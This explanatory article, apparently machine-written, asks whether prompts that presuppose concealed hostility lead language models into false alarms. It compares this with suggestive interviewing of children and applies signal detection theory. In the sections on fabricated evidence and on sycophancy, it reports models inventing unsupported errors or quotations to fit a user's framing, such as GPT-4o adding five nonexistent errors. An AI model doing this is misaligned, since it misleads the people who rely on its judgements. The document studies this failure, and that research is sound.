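# How detection-oriented instructions make language models find hidden meanings that are not there

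## What counts as finding a hidden meaning that is not there?

A language model is a program that has learned, from a large body of text, to continue or answer whatever text it receives. People use these models to judge other people's writing. Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) list personnel screening and content moderation among the uses in *CEI*, a collection of test cases for reading indirect remarks. Such work often relies on a detection-oriented instruction, a prompt that tells a model to look for a particular concealed thing in a text, such as hostility, manipulation, a lie, a coded message or an error. The instruction itself may produce some of the findings, much as interviewers once drew false reports from children by asking questions that conveyed the answer they expected. Testing this requires a way to tell when a finding is false, which is harder than it sounds when the finding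 is hostility.

### One message, three instructions

Suppose a project manager has waited two weeks for a budget file. A fault in the finance system caused the delay, and everyone involved knows it. When the file arrives, the manager writes to the colleague who sent it, "Thanks for finally sending this." The manager means it as thanks, with some shared relief. This example and the model answers that follow are illustrations, not test results.

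A model told to "Summarise this" might answer that the sender thanks the recipient for something that took a while to arrive. The instruction presupposes only that there is a text with content to condense. The model would mention hostility only if it were a prominent part of the message.

The question "Is there any hostility here?" raises the possibility of hostility, but the model can answer yes or no. A model that replies "probably not, though 'finally' could carry some impatience" has done what the user asked.

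"Identify the concealed hostility" presupposes that the message is hostile, so a model can answer "there is none" only by rejecting the instruction. The word "concealed" makes this worse. Someone concealing hostility would also sound friendly, so the thanks in the message stops counting as a sign of good will. A model that follows the instruction might answer that "finally" accuses the recipient of lateness and that the thanks is there to make the accusation deniable, which sounds perceptive but is wrong in this case.

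The question and the command are both detection-oriented instructions, so comparing them measures the effect of presupposing hostility rather than the effect of mentioning it. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, used a similar pair of prompts for proofreading: "Does this text have errors?" and "This text has errors—find them."

### False alarms, fabricated evidence and defensible readings

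A false alarm is a report of a hidden meaning that is not there. The answer about a deniable accusation is a false alarm because the story establishes what the manager meant.

Fabricated evidence is a quotation, reading or reason that a model gives for a detection but the text does not support. A model would be fabricating evidence if it falsely quoted the manager as writing "at long last", or reported a missing greeting in a message that opened with one. Yang reports a proofreading case in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, asked neutrally about a passage with four errors, gave one valid correction. When told that the passage had exactly six errors, it repeated that correction and added five unsupported ones, four of them about nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

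The two faults can occur separately. A model can raise a false alarm based on an accurate quotation, as with "finally". It can also correctly judge a message to be hostile while quoting words that nobody wrote, and a test that scores only the yes-or-no answer will not detect the invented quotation.

Some readings of an ambiguous text are defensible. A stranger who sees only "Thanks for finally sending this" and knows nothing about the finance system can fairly read it as a mild reproach, and that may be the most likely reading. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) makes a similar distinction for text labelling. It separates labels that people assign for invalid reasons, such as misunderstanding the instructions, from labels that differ but are all valid because the wording is ambiguous. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*,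 give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where either the bird or the cage could be the one that talks. Their statistical model of labelling has separate terms for the difficulty of the item, the labeller's lasting tendencies and passing lapses such as fatigue. One version also allows the true label to differ between labellers.

A tester can't tell these cases apart from the model's answer alone. "The word 'finally' suggests impatience" could be a correct detection, a false alarm or a defensible reading. The tester can catch the crudest fabrications by checking that any words the model quotes appear in the text. Beyond that, the tester needs information from outside the answer, and there are two ways to get it.

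One way to establish that a hidden meaning is absent is to use clean texts, which are known not to contain it. An example is "Thanks for sending this", without "finally" before "sending". If a model reports hostility there, that is a false alarm. The other way is to use agreed labels. Several people read each text independently, without seeing the model's answer, and the tester keeps the texts on which they agree. *EVADE* (2025) describes a refinement of this method from a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. After people have labelled the items and explained their labels, a second round of judging checks whether each explanation supports its label. This separates labelling mistakes from differences in interpretation, and the same check would suit the reasons that a model gives.

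### Why hostility is harder to label than a grammar error

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested whether models could spot ungrammatical sentences in 30 languages. They included a language only if it had a widely accepted standard form, an institution that codifies it, and educated native speakers who would broadly agree on whether a sentence is grammatical. They left out Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. They concede that no standard is wholly uncontested, but within these limits a tester can correct a sentence with one known error and be fairly sure that no errors remain.

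People can disagree about how to label even a language learner's errors. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two people with experience teaching English chose the same tag for an error 63% of the time in a first batch and 76% in a third, after they had discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. They had to name the type of error, which is harder than deciding whether there is one.

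For hostility, doubt about intent is part of the definition. *To complain or not to complain*, a study of incivility at work in Australia and Singapore, quotes a definition that includes "ambiguous intent to harm the target". It adds that someone may forget to say "thank you" and a hypersensitive recipient may still take the omission as rude. *Two-dimensional assessments of civility and incivility at work* holds that the experience of a behaviour determines whether it was uncivil. On that view, two colleagues can disagree about whether a message is uncivil without either being mistaken, and no text can be assumed civil to every reader. A tester does not have to settle this dispute, but does have to say whether the labels follow what the writer meant or how readers took it.

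In *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), three native speakers labelled 10,000 Persian tweets under detailed written guidelines, after a pilot round. Their agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful, but 0.51 for implicit hate, which is hostility conveyed through sarcasm, metaphor, insinuation or allusion, without open slurs. When the labellers marked the words that carried the hate, kappa was 0.64 for explicit cases and 0.44 for implicit ones. People who see hidden hostility often point to different words, so a model that points to an unexpected word has not necessarily made anything up. Among the kinds of implicit hate, agreement was lowest (0.43) for cultural and historical references, mainly because some labellers recognised an allusion that others missed.

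Chun and colleagues found much lower agreement. Three students read each of 300 short scenes from work, family and social life, with remarks such as "That's certainly one approach", and named the speaker's emotion. All three agreed on 14% of the scenes, and each gave a different answer on 31%. Kappa was 0.22 for passive aggression. In one scene, a sibling keeps leaving the cooking to the speaker, who says "I can make dinner again, don't worry about me". One student labeled the emotion sadness, another surprise and the third joy.

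These figures probably overstate how much readers disagree about hostility. The students chose among eight emotions, not between "hostile" and "harmless", and they had no practice round. In 38 of the 94 scenes where their labels split three ways, they still agreed on whether the feeling was pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. The Persian study is the better guide because the same people labelled explicit and implicit hate under the same rules, though hateful tweets are quite different from office email. Neither study measured how well people agree about concealed hostility in ordinary messages. Tests for false alarms are best run on texts that readers agree are harmless, because a model's answers on ambiguous texts can show which reading it favours but not that it is wrong.

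### Telling better judgement from a readier yes

Even with good labels, counting correct answers is not enough, because a judge can find more hostility by saying yes more often. Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the early 1950s for radar and the study of perception, separately measures how well a judge tells hostile texts from harmless ones and how readily it says yes. Each text is either hostile or harmless, and the judge says yes or no to it, so there are four possible results.

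| | Judge says yes | Judge says no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostility is present | Hit | Miss |
| Hostility is absent | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of hostile texts that get a yes. The false alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless texts that get a yes. The other two rates follow from these, since every hostile text that is not a hit is a miss.

The theory assumes that each text gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is hostile. Hostile texts give more on average, but the two groups overlap, so some harmless texts look more hostile than some hostile ones. The judge labels a text hostile whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms. To get more hits and fewer false alarms, the judge has to reduce the overlap by getting better at telling the groups apart.

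Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out how to compute both quantities from the two rates:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the bell curve that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. The point is measured from the middle in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. A share of 0.50 gives 0, because half the area lies to the left of the middle. A share of 0.05 gives −1.64, and a share of 0.95 gives 1.64.

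Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two groups of evidence. When d' is 0, the judge cannot tell hostile texts from harmless ones. The value c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the groups. The judge is cautious when c is positive and ready to say yes when c is negative.

Take two imaginary judges who each read 100 hostile and 100 harmless messages.

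| | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(FA) | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious judge | 50 | 5 | 0 | −1.64 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Ready judge | 95 | 50 | 1.64 | 0 | 1.64 | −0.82 |

The ready judge catches 45 more hostile messages and wrongly accuses 45 more harmless ones. Both get 145 of the 200 right, and both have the same d'. Someone who looked only at the hits would think the ready judge far more perceptive. A judge who really was more perceptive might score 95 hits with 5 false alarms, for a d' of about 3.3. (In an office where nearly every message is harmless, the ready judge's extra false alarms would also far outnumber the extra hits.)

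Wording alone can shift people's criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Language models also differ in their criterion. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared how two small models, Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, decide when to call an outside software tool in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. Their accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

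Models do not always lean towards reporting a problem. On deliberately difficult sentences, Burkert and colleagues found that models tended to accept ungrammatical text rather than raise false alarms. A claim that models raise too many false alarms therefore needs evidence for each task and prompt.

The formulas need some care when applied to language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) uses the theory to measure performance, not to explain how a model works inside. The simple d' also assumes that the evidence has the same spread in both groups, and this assumption failed in every condition when Cacioli tested three small models on factual questions. d' can then change even when only the criterion has moved, so a small rise in d' under a new prompt is weak evidence of sharper judgement. Both d' and the criterion describe only the yes-or-no answers, not whether the model fabricated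 its reasons.

### What the instruction might add

Sycophancy and post-training could each help explain why an instruction has an effect. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want, and a user who writes "Identify the concealed hostility" seems to believe that there is some. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Such an assistant might report hostility because it was instructed to find some, whatever the user believes.

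Researchers can hold the model and the texts fixed, change only the instruction, and check whether the detection-oriented instruction adds false alarms on clean texts. They can also check whether it has other effects, such as adding hits that a neutral request would have missed, and whether those hits come from better judgement or only from a lower threshold for reporting a hidden meaning.

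## How did suggestive interviewing produce false reports, and what reduced them?

In 1983 a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, told the police that a teacher at the McMartin Preschool had molested her son. The police wrote to other parents, and interviewers at a Los Angeles clinic questioned hundreds of current and former pupils. *The New Wave in Children's Suggestibility Research* (Lyon, 1999) quotes a passage by the psychologists Stephen Ceci and Maggie Bruck, which says the interviewers alleged that 369 children were victims. Some children described bizarre rituals. Nine children testified at the trial, and the prosecution ended in 1990 without a conviction.

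Nobody can now establish what each child experienced, so the case alone does not prove that the interviews produced the accusations. Experimenters avoid this problem by staging an event, so they know what happened. A child's report of anything else is false, just as a report of hostility in a text that contains none is a false alarm.

### What the McMartin interviewers did

Garven, Wood and colleagues (1998), in *More than suggestion*, took techniques from transcripts of the McMartin interviews and tested them on preschool children. A stranger visited the children's class, read a story and handed out treats. About a week later, an interviewer asked each child whether the visitor had done various things, including misdeeds he had not committed, such as breaking a toy. The interviewer used only suggestive questions with 30 of the children, and the rate of false accusations was 17%. The interviewer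 added the McMartin techniques with the other 36, and the rate was 58%.

To explain the gap, *More than suggestion* proposes a model called SIRR, short for suggestive questions, social influence, reinforcement and removal from direct experience.

A suggestive question conveys the answer the interviewer expects, usually by bringing up something the child has not mentioned. For example, an interviewer might ask "Did he break a toy?" when the child has said nothing about toys. The child can then make a false accusation just by agreeing.

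Social influence is pressure from what other people say or think. For example, an interviewer might tell a child that the other children have already explained what happened. If the child then says no, they contradict their friends as well as an adult.

Reinforcement means rewarding some answers and punishing others. The interviewer praises a child who accuses the visitor, and shows disappointment or asks again when a child denies that anything happened.

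Removal from direct experience is an interviewing technique that invites the child to answer from something other than memory, by pretending, guessing what might have happened, or letting a puppet reply. Adults who hear the answer later may still take it for a memory.

The 1998 experiment combined several techniques, so it could not show which of them caused the false reports. *Allegations of wrongdoing* (Garven, Wood and Malpass, 2000) tested two of them with 120 children aged 5 to 7: reinforcement, and telling the child what other witnesses had supposedly said. Children who received reinforcement made false allegations against a classroom visitor 35% of the time, compared with 12% in the control group. When interviewers asked about fantastic events, such as a helicopter taking the child away from school, the rate of false allegations was 52% with reinforcement and 5% without.

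The control children were less willing to agree that a helicopter ride had happened than an ordinary misdeed, as one would expect if they were consulting their memories. The reinforced children showed the opposite pattern, probably because they had learned which answers the interviewer liked and were no longer trying to report the past. If the fantastic questions came later in the interview, they had also had more time to learn this. The reinforced children repeated the allegations when an interviewer questioned them again without reinforcement, so a careful second interview does not undo the effects of a bad first one.

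### Questions that take the event for granted

Even without praise or pressure, a question that presupposes an event can produce a false report, because the person answering may take the event for granted too.

Thompson (2005), in *False Memory*, describes a well-known experiment on adults by the American psychologist Elizabeth Loftus. People watched a short film in which two cars collided. The experimenter asked some of them how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, asked others how fast they were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked a control group nothing about speed. A week later everyone answered a question about whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none. In the original paper, which Loftus wrote with John Palmer in 1974, 16 of the 50 people in the "smashed" group said they had seen glass, compared with 7 of 50 in the "hit" group and 6 of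 50 in the control group. (Thompson prints these counts as percentages, which halves the size of the effect.)

"Smashed" implies a violent crash but does not mention glass, so the viewers supplied that detail themselves. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), Loftus tested a question that named a false detail outright. She asked some viewers of another film how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road, although the film showed no barn. A week later, 17% of them said they had seen a barn, compared with 3% of viewers whose question had not mentioned one.

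Lyon recounts an early twentieth-century experiment that found the same effect in preschool children. Lipmann and Wendriner asked them about a room that had no cabinet. The question "Is the door open in the cabinet in the room?" drew almost ten times as many false yeses as "Is there a cabinet in the room?" Both questions mention a cabinet, but answering no to the first means only that the door is shut, while answering no to the second denies that there is a cabinet.

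People in these experiments answered from memory, but a person or language model judging a text with it in view can reread it. The results may therefore not apply to such judgments.

### Sam Stone

A Texas murder case led Michelle Leichtman and Stephen Ceci to study what happens when such questions follow a warning about someone's character. A girl had testified that she saw the defendant, Fred Macias, with blood on his shirt and a weapon in his hand. Her mother had told her many times that Macias was a bad man, and adults had interviewed her repeatedly. Macias worked in a salsa factory, and the girl later swore that she had seen "red stuff" on his shirt and at first did not know whether it was blood or chili. She said of the interviews, "I thought they wanted me to be certain, so I said I was certain". She made this statement 12 days before Macias's scheduled execution. The court stayed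 the execution, and he eventually went free.

The girl had probably seen something real but ambiguous, and a belief about Macias determined how she interpreted it. Leichtman and Ceci (1995) separated the effect of such a belief from the effect of the questioning in *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports*. A man called Sam Stone visited the day-care classes of 176 children aged 3 to 6. He said hello, told them he liked the story the teacher was reading, walked around the room and waved goodbye. He damaged nothing during the visit, which lasted about two minutes.

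In the stereotype condition, research assistants told the children 12 stories about Sam Stone in the month before the visit. He was kind but clumsy in all of them. In one, he borrowed a Barbie doll, fell on the stairs and broke its arm.

Children in the suggestion condition heard no stories, but in interviews after the visit they were asked questions that presupposed Sam Stone had dirtied a bear or ripped a book. For example, interviewers asked, "Was Sam Stone happy or sad that he got that bear dirty?" Another group had both the stories and the suggestive interviews. The control group had neither, and interviewers asked these children neutrally what Sam Stone had done.

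Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer questioned every child in the same way. She asked the child to describe everything that had happened, then asked about a book and a teddy bear. If a child said that Sam Stone had damaged one of them, she asked whether the child had seen this or only heard about it. She gently challenged children who claimed to have seen it, with questions such as "You didn't really see him do this, did you?"

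The table below gives the results for the children aged 3 and 4. The second column is the share of children, and the later columns are shares of their answers.

| Condition | Raised a misdeed unprompted | Said he did it when asked | Claimed to have seen it | Still claimed it when challenged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Stereotype | 0% | 37% | 18% | 10% |
| Suggestion | 21% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
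| Both | 46% | 72% | 44% | 21% |

The stories about a clumsy man never led a child to volunteer a false accusation, but they made children much more likely to agree when someone asked about damage. The presupposing questions did lead children to volunteer false accusations. Children aged 5 and 6 did better, but 14% of those asked only the presupposing questions still raised a misdeed unprompted, as did 30% of those who also heard the stories.

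The younger children dropped most of their false claims when the interviewer checked them. In the combined condition, they accused Sam Stone in 72% of their answers, claimed to have seen the misdeed in 44%, and stood by the claim when challenged in 21%. Many of the children may have been repeating what they had heard without picturing it. But a challenge encourages denial, just as the earlier questions encouraged agreement, so a child who withdraws a claim does not necessarily remember the visit correctly.

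Leichtman and Ceci assigned eight whole classes to the four conditions so that classmates would not discuss different interviews with each other. With only about two classes per condition, some of the difference between conditions could come from differences between classes. This probably doesn't explain the main result, because the gap between 0% and 46% is so wide, but the smaller differences are less certain.

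### Detailed reports and confident experts

Besides saying yes, the children added details that no interviewer had suggested. One said that Sam Stone had taken the bear to a bathroom, soaked it in hot water and then rubbed crayon on it. A 5-year-old said he had painted ice cream onto the bear with a brush. These details are the counterpart of a model's fabricated evidence, and a listener might reasonably take them as a sign that the child had been there.

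Leichtman and Ceci tested whether professionals would believe these false reports. They showed videos of three children from the combined condition to 119 researchers and clinicians who worked on children's testimony. A 3-year-old girl made the most false claims, including that Sam Stone had thrown things in the air and had brought a second Sam Stone with him. A 4-year-old girl gave an entirely accurate account, and the 5-year-old boy with the ice cream story fell between the two. The professionals rated the 3-year-old as the most credible and the 4-year-old as the least credible.

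The professionals correctly doubted that there was a second Sam Stone. They were undecided about whether he had dirtied the bear, and wrongly felt fairly sure that he had ripped a book and thrown something in the air. Leichtman and Ceci analysed the ratings with signal detection theory and found that the professionals' d' was close to zero, meaning they could not tell the true reports from the false ones. The false accounts were longer and more detailed. The girl whose account was accurate had little to describe, since almost nothing had happened.

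Three videos are a very small sample, and Leichtman and Ceci chose them to represent the range of answers rather than at random. They got the same result from more than 1,500 psychiatrists, social workers and psychologists who saw the same tapes, but a larger audience cannot make up for having only three children. Professionals again did no better than chance with 10 children from another experiment. Interviewers had questioned all these children suggestively for weeks. The results mean that detail and confidence are poor guides to whether a report is true after such questioning, though adults may still recognise some false reports.

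### When the questioner already believes it

The interviewers in the Sam Stone study followed a script, but interviewers in real investigations choose their own questions, and their existing beliefs affect what they ask.

*Jeopardy in the Courtroom* (Ceci and Bruck, 1995) describes an experiment in which preschool children played a game similar to Simon Says, and a trained social worker interviewed them about it a month later. The researchers first gave her a one-page account of what might have happened, which was partly false for some of the children. They told her to start by letting the child talk freely and then to use whatever methods she thought would produce the most accurate account. When her information was correct, the children's reports were almost entirely accurate. When it was wrong, 34% of the 3- and 4-year-olds and 18% of the 5- and 6-year-olds confirmed at least one thing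 that had not happened. Her false belief was enough to produce these errors, even though she was trying to get the facts and had not been told to lead the children.

In *What Did the Janitor Do?* (1997), William Thompson, Alison Clarke-Stewart and Stephen Lepore had children watch a man playing a janitor, who either cleaned some toys or handled them roughly. An interviewer then questioned the children in an accusing, excusing or neutral way. Children with a neutral interviewer described what they had seen. When the interviewer's suggestions contradicted the event, many children soon changed their account to fit them. This happened with both accusing and excusing interviewers, so an interviewer who is sure that nothing happened can also get a false account.

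Lyon quotes Ceci and Bruck, who describe the fault in suggestive interviewing as "an attachment to a single hypothesis". These interviewers ask about the events they suspect and leave out questions whose answers could count against the suspicion. They stop asking about a point once the child says yes but keep asking after a no, so they would collect more confirmations than denials even if the child answered partly at random.

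Belief also affects investigators who only judge a statement. In *"He's Guilty!"* (2002), Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin used signal detection theory to reanalyse earlier studies of people judging whether others were lying. Police investigators and people trained in lie detection were no better than people who were neither at telling lies from true statements (the same d'), but they were more inclined to call a statement deceptive (a lower criterion). Meissner and Kassin then tested investigators from the United States and Canada on videos of people lying or telling the truth about a mock crime. Investigators with more experience or training were more inclined to answer "deceptive", but they were no more accurate.

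An earlier experiment by Kassin and Christina Fong, *"I'm Innocent!"* (1999), used the same videos with students, some of whom were first trained in the verbal and behavioural signs that police manuals associate with lying. The trained students were less accurate than the untrained ones, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their judgements. The training had taught them signs they could cite whether or not the person was lying.

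People detect lies only slightly better than chance in most experiments, so the training had little skill to build on. Training may well make judgement more accurate where the signs are more reliable, but the police studies show that it can also make people accuse more readily without improving their judgement.

### Asking differently

Researchers responded by changing how interviewers ask questions. The best-known example is the protocol of the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD), a US government research agency, which gives the interviewer a detailed script. The interviewer first explains the rules of the conversation and has the child practise by describing a harmless recent event. The part about the suspected offence opens with an invitation such as "Tell me everything that happened", and the interviewer then asks for more about what the child has just mentioned.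 More specific questions come next, and yes-or-no questions come only at the end, if essential details are still missing. The script contains no questions that presuppose an answer.

Lyon reports on a study in which Michael Lamb and colleagues classified what Israeli investigators said to children in real cases. Only 2% of the investigators' utterances invited an open-ended answer, while 9% implied a desired answer or assumed details that the child had not given. *A Structured Forensic Interview Protocol Improves the Quality and Informativeness of Investigative Interviews with Children* (2007), by Lamb, Yael Orbach and colleagues, reviews field studies in several countries. Interviewers who used the protocol asked at least three times as many open-ended questions as before, and about half as many yes-or-no, multiple-choice and suggestive ones. Lamb and colleagues found in 2002 that interviewers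 slipped back towards their old habits when they stopped getting regular feedback.

The field studies found large changes in the interviewers' questions, but they could not count how many false reports the protocol prevented, because researchers usually do not know what happened in a real case. The evidence that open-ended questions are safer comes from staged events. In the Sam Stone study, no child in the control group gave a false report when the interviewer asked for everything that had happened. When she then asked these children about the book and the bear, 10% of the younger ones' answers were false.

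Children can also fail to report real events when asked open-ended questions. Lyon describes a study by Karen Saywitz, Gail Goodman and colleagues of 72 girls aged 5 and 7 who had a medical check-up. The check-up included a genital examination for half of the girls and a spinal examination for the rest. When an interviewer asked openly what had happened, no girl falsely reported genital touching, but only 8 of the 36 girls who had had the genital examination mentioned one of the two kinds of touching it involved. When the interviewer pointed to a doll and asked directly about that touching, 31 of the 36 confirmed it, and 1 of 35 girls in the other group falsely said yes.

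The direct question gives a d' of about 3, which is very good, though a single false yes out of 35 is too few to estimate it precisely. A judge with that sensitivity who set the criterion high enough to get only 8 hits out of 36 would almost never raise a false alarm, so the results of the open question fit the same d'. The direct question may have only made the girls readier to say yes, which was useful here because most of the yeses it added were true. Each girl also had only one interview, and repeated questioning might have drawn more false reports. Saywitz and colleagues acknowledged that the girls in the comparison group had no motive to distort what they reported.

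### Permission to say "I don't know"

Adults often ask children questions whose answers they already know, as teachers do, and a child may assume that the interviewer is doing the same. Under the protocol's opening rules, the interviewer therefore says that she was not there and does not know what happened. She tells the child that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer and that the child should correct her if she gets something wrong. She then tests whether the child follows these rules, for instance by asking a question the child cannot answer or by deliberately misstating the child's age.

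An experiment that Lyon cites supports the first of these rules. Michael Toglia and colleagues had interviewers make misleading suggestions about a story to children aged 4 to 8. The children's error rate was 33% when the interviewer claimed to know the story well and 18% when the interviewer claimed not to remember much of it. The suggestions were equally false, but the children had less reason to defer to an interviewer who claimed to remember little.

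Karen Saywitz and Susan Moan-Hardie tested a fuller version in *Reducing the Potential for Distortion of Childhood Memories* (1994). They taught 7-year-olds to resist misleading questions and to say when they did not know an answer. The children made fewer errors on misleading questions, but in the first version of the training they also said "I don't know" to some questions they could have answered, so the researchers revised it. Permission to decline can make a child more cautious about every question, which raises the criterion for answering without improving memory. Researchers who count only false answers will not see whether children have become more cautious or remember better.

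Sonja Brubacher, Debra Poole and Jason Dickinson reviewed the research on such rules in 2015 and found that only "I don't know" had been studied much. There was much less evidence for "correct me if I get something wrong", even though interview guidelines commonly include it.

### Making the investigator consider being wrong

Interviewers can follow every rule about wording and still pursue only one explanation, so guidelines advise them to test rival explanations. If a child says that an uncle touched her, the interviewer should ask questions that could reveal that he was bathing her or giving her medical treatment, as well as questions that could reveal abuse.

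Barbara O'Brien measured something close to this in *Prime Suspect* (2009), though with adults reading a mock police file rather than interviewing a child. Participants asked to name a suspect partway through the file became more biased towards evidence against that person. The bias was weaker when O'Brien also asked them to explain why their suspect might be the wrong one. Asking them to name more suspects did not help in the same way. People can easily list alternatives without taking any of them seriously, but they have to look at the evidence on the other side to explain how they could be wrong. This is only one set of experiments, and no participant had a detective's stake in the outcome.

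### Lyon's criticism and the reply

Thomas Lyon, a law professor at the University of Southern California, accepted that the experiments had produced false reports but objected to the conclusions researchers and courts were drawing from them about ordinary child abuse cases.

His first objection is that the experiments use methods that interviewers rarely use. Ceci and Bruck called their Sam Stone questions "leading", a word that also covers questions a child can answer no to, such as "Did anyone ever touch you in a bad place at naptime?" The Sam Stone questions presupposed the misdeed and asked for details of it. In several samples of real interviews, only about a tenth of the questions implied an answer or assumed details the child had not mentioned. One group of researchers found 3 interviews out of 42 in which the interviewer told the child what someone else had said about the abuse.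 Another group examined 97 interviews and found none in which the interviewer asked the child to show with dolls how abuse might have happened.

Ceci and Bruck had based their impression of real interviews largely on transcripts sent to them by professionals, mainly defence lawyers, who had a reason to send the worst ones. In 1994 Ceci reported potentially suggestive methods in a third of the cases he had reviewed, and in 1995 he and his colleagues reported "highly improper" techniques in the vast majority. They had not counted systematically, so no one could tell whether the interviews, the sample or the standard had changed. Ceci later said he had a hunch that most interviews were done well.

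*Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases* (2006) analysed 54 interviews from those two cases and from a child protection service. (Kelly Michaels was a nursery school teacher in New Jersey whose conviction an appeal court overturned in 1993.) Interviewers in the two daycare cases used suggestive techniques far more often than the child protection workers did. This supports Lyon's view that the famous cases were unusual, and confirms that the interviewers in them used the suggestive techniques their critics had alleged.

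Lyon's second objection is that interviewers who avoid every direct question will miss more children who keep silent about abuse. Children may do so out of fear, embarrassment or loyalty to the abuser, who is usually someone close to them. He cites research by Louanne Lawson and Mark Chaffin in which 57% of children with a sexually transmitted disease did not disclose any abuse when first interviewed. The same reluctance may also make it harder to persuade children to make a false allegation of abuse than one about a teddy bear. Goodman's experiments had found that children resisted false suggestions about abuse better than other false suggestions.

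His third objection concerns the base rate, which is the share of interviewed children who really were abused. Suppose an interviewing method leads 30% of abused children to report abuse and 10% of other children to report it falsely. The higher the base rate, the more likely a report is to be true. Lyon works out the results for 100 children at base rates of 80% and 50%. The last row below extends his calculation to 10%.

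| Abused children out of 100 | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 24 | 2 | 92% |
| 50 | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 3 | 9 | 25% |

The method's precision is the share of its reports that are true. Interviewers normally question children when someone already suspects abuse, so Lyon thinks the upper rows are closer to real practice. If interviewers used the same method on every child in a school, most of the reports would be false.

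Lyon also criticises Ceci's comparison with a drug that cures cancer in some people and causes it in others. Ceci thought doctors should probably not give such a drug to everyone, even if 80% of them had cancer. Lyon replies that the answer depends on how many people it cures and how many it harms, and that refusing it without these figures means treating any false allegation as unacceptable whatever the benefit. He says openly that his priority is abused children who have difficulty telling anyone.

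Ceci and the law professor Richard Friedman replied in *The Suggestibility of Children* (2000). They argued that research had established that young children are significantly suggestible, and that studies of real interviews showed suggestive techniques to be common enough to create a serious risk. The two sides disagreed about how common these techniques were partly because they read the same figures differently. If a tenth of an interviewer's questions are suggestive, most are not, but an average interview still contains five to ten suggestive questions.

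They also argue that even if false allegations are uncommon, a small chance that a child's report is false can matter a great deal, because a criminal court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. They used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to show that the weight of a child's report depends on how much more likely a child is to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suggestive questioning reduces that weight by adding false reports, even when it also brings out some true ones.

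In Lyon's most favourable figures, 2 out of 26 reports are false. A social worker could easily accept that error rate when deciding whether to look further into a child's safety, but if juries convicted on each report alone, about 1 in 13 of the people they convicted would be innocent.

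## Does telling a model to look for hidden hostility make it find hostility in harmless text?

The experiments on children kept the event the same and changed how the interviewer asked about it. A comparable test of hidden hostility would give a language model the same harmless messages with and without a warning that they might conceal hostility, but no published experiment appears to have done this. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from research on hate speech, rude comments and manipulative conversations. Most of it measures how often models raise false alarms, not how many more they raise when given a warning.

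### Adding a sentence about hidden meaning

The closest test on recent models concerns irony. Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, studied yinyang, a style of Chinese social media post in which the writer mocks an opinion by pretending to share it. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had to label ironic statements as toxic, discriminatory or suspected misinformation. When Zhou told them to go by the writer's real intention instead of the literal meaning, their error rate fell from 28.8% to 19.2%. Telling them only to be careful reduced it by 2 points, so most of the improvement probably came from the mention of irony.

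Zhou also tried both prompts on 80 neutral texts in the same ironic style. The false alarm rate was 60.2% with the ordinary prompt and 63.0% with the irony instruction. With so few texts, the true effect could range from a small decrease to an increase of almost 9 points. When the answer options did not include "benign", the rates were 83.6% and 86.8%. Offering that option cut false alarms by about 23 points, far more than the irony instruction added.

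A warning about hidden meaning helps more than it harms on these figures. But Zhou's instruction was to find the writer's real intention, which may be innocent, while "identify the concealed hostility" allows only a hostile reading. The models also flagged most of the neutral texts without any warning, so there were fewer left that a warning could make them flag.

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, came close to the missing experiment. They built definitions of hate speech out of interchangeable sentences and put them into prompts for three small open models. One sentence says that hate speech can be implicit, conveyed in "indirect or coded language" through irony, stereotypes or misinformation. Some of their prompts differ only in whether they include that sentence.

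In one pair of prompts that Melis and colleagues compared, both prompts said that attacks on a person's character, ideas or opinions do not count as hate speech, but only one included a sentence about implicit hate. With that sentence, the model Mistral-7B wrongly flagged 26.0% of harmless posts that resemble hate speech, up from 23.3%, and missed 21.8% of a group of difficult hateful posts, down from 27.1%. The sentence therefore increased both hits and false alarms, as a lower threshold for flagging posts would, though hits increased more.

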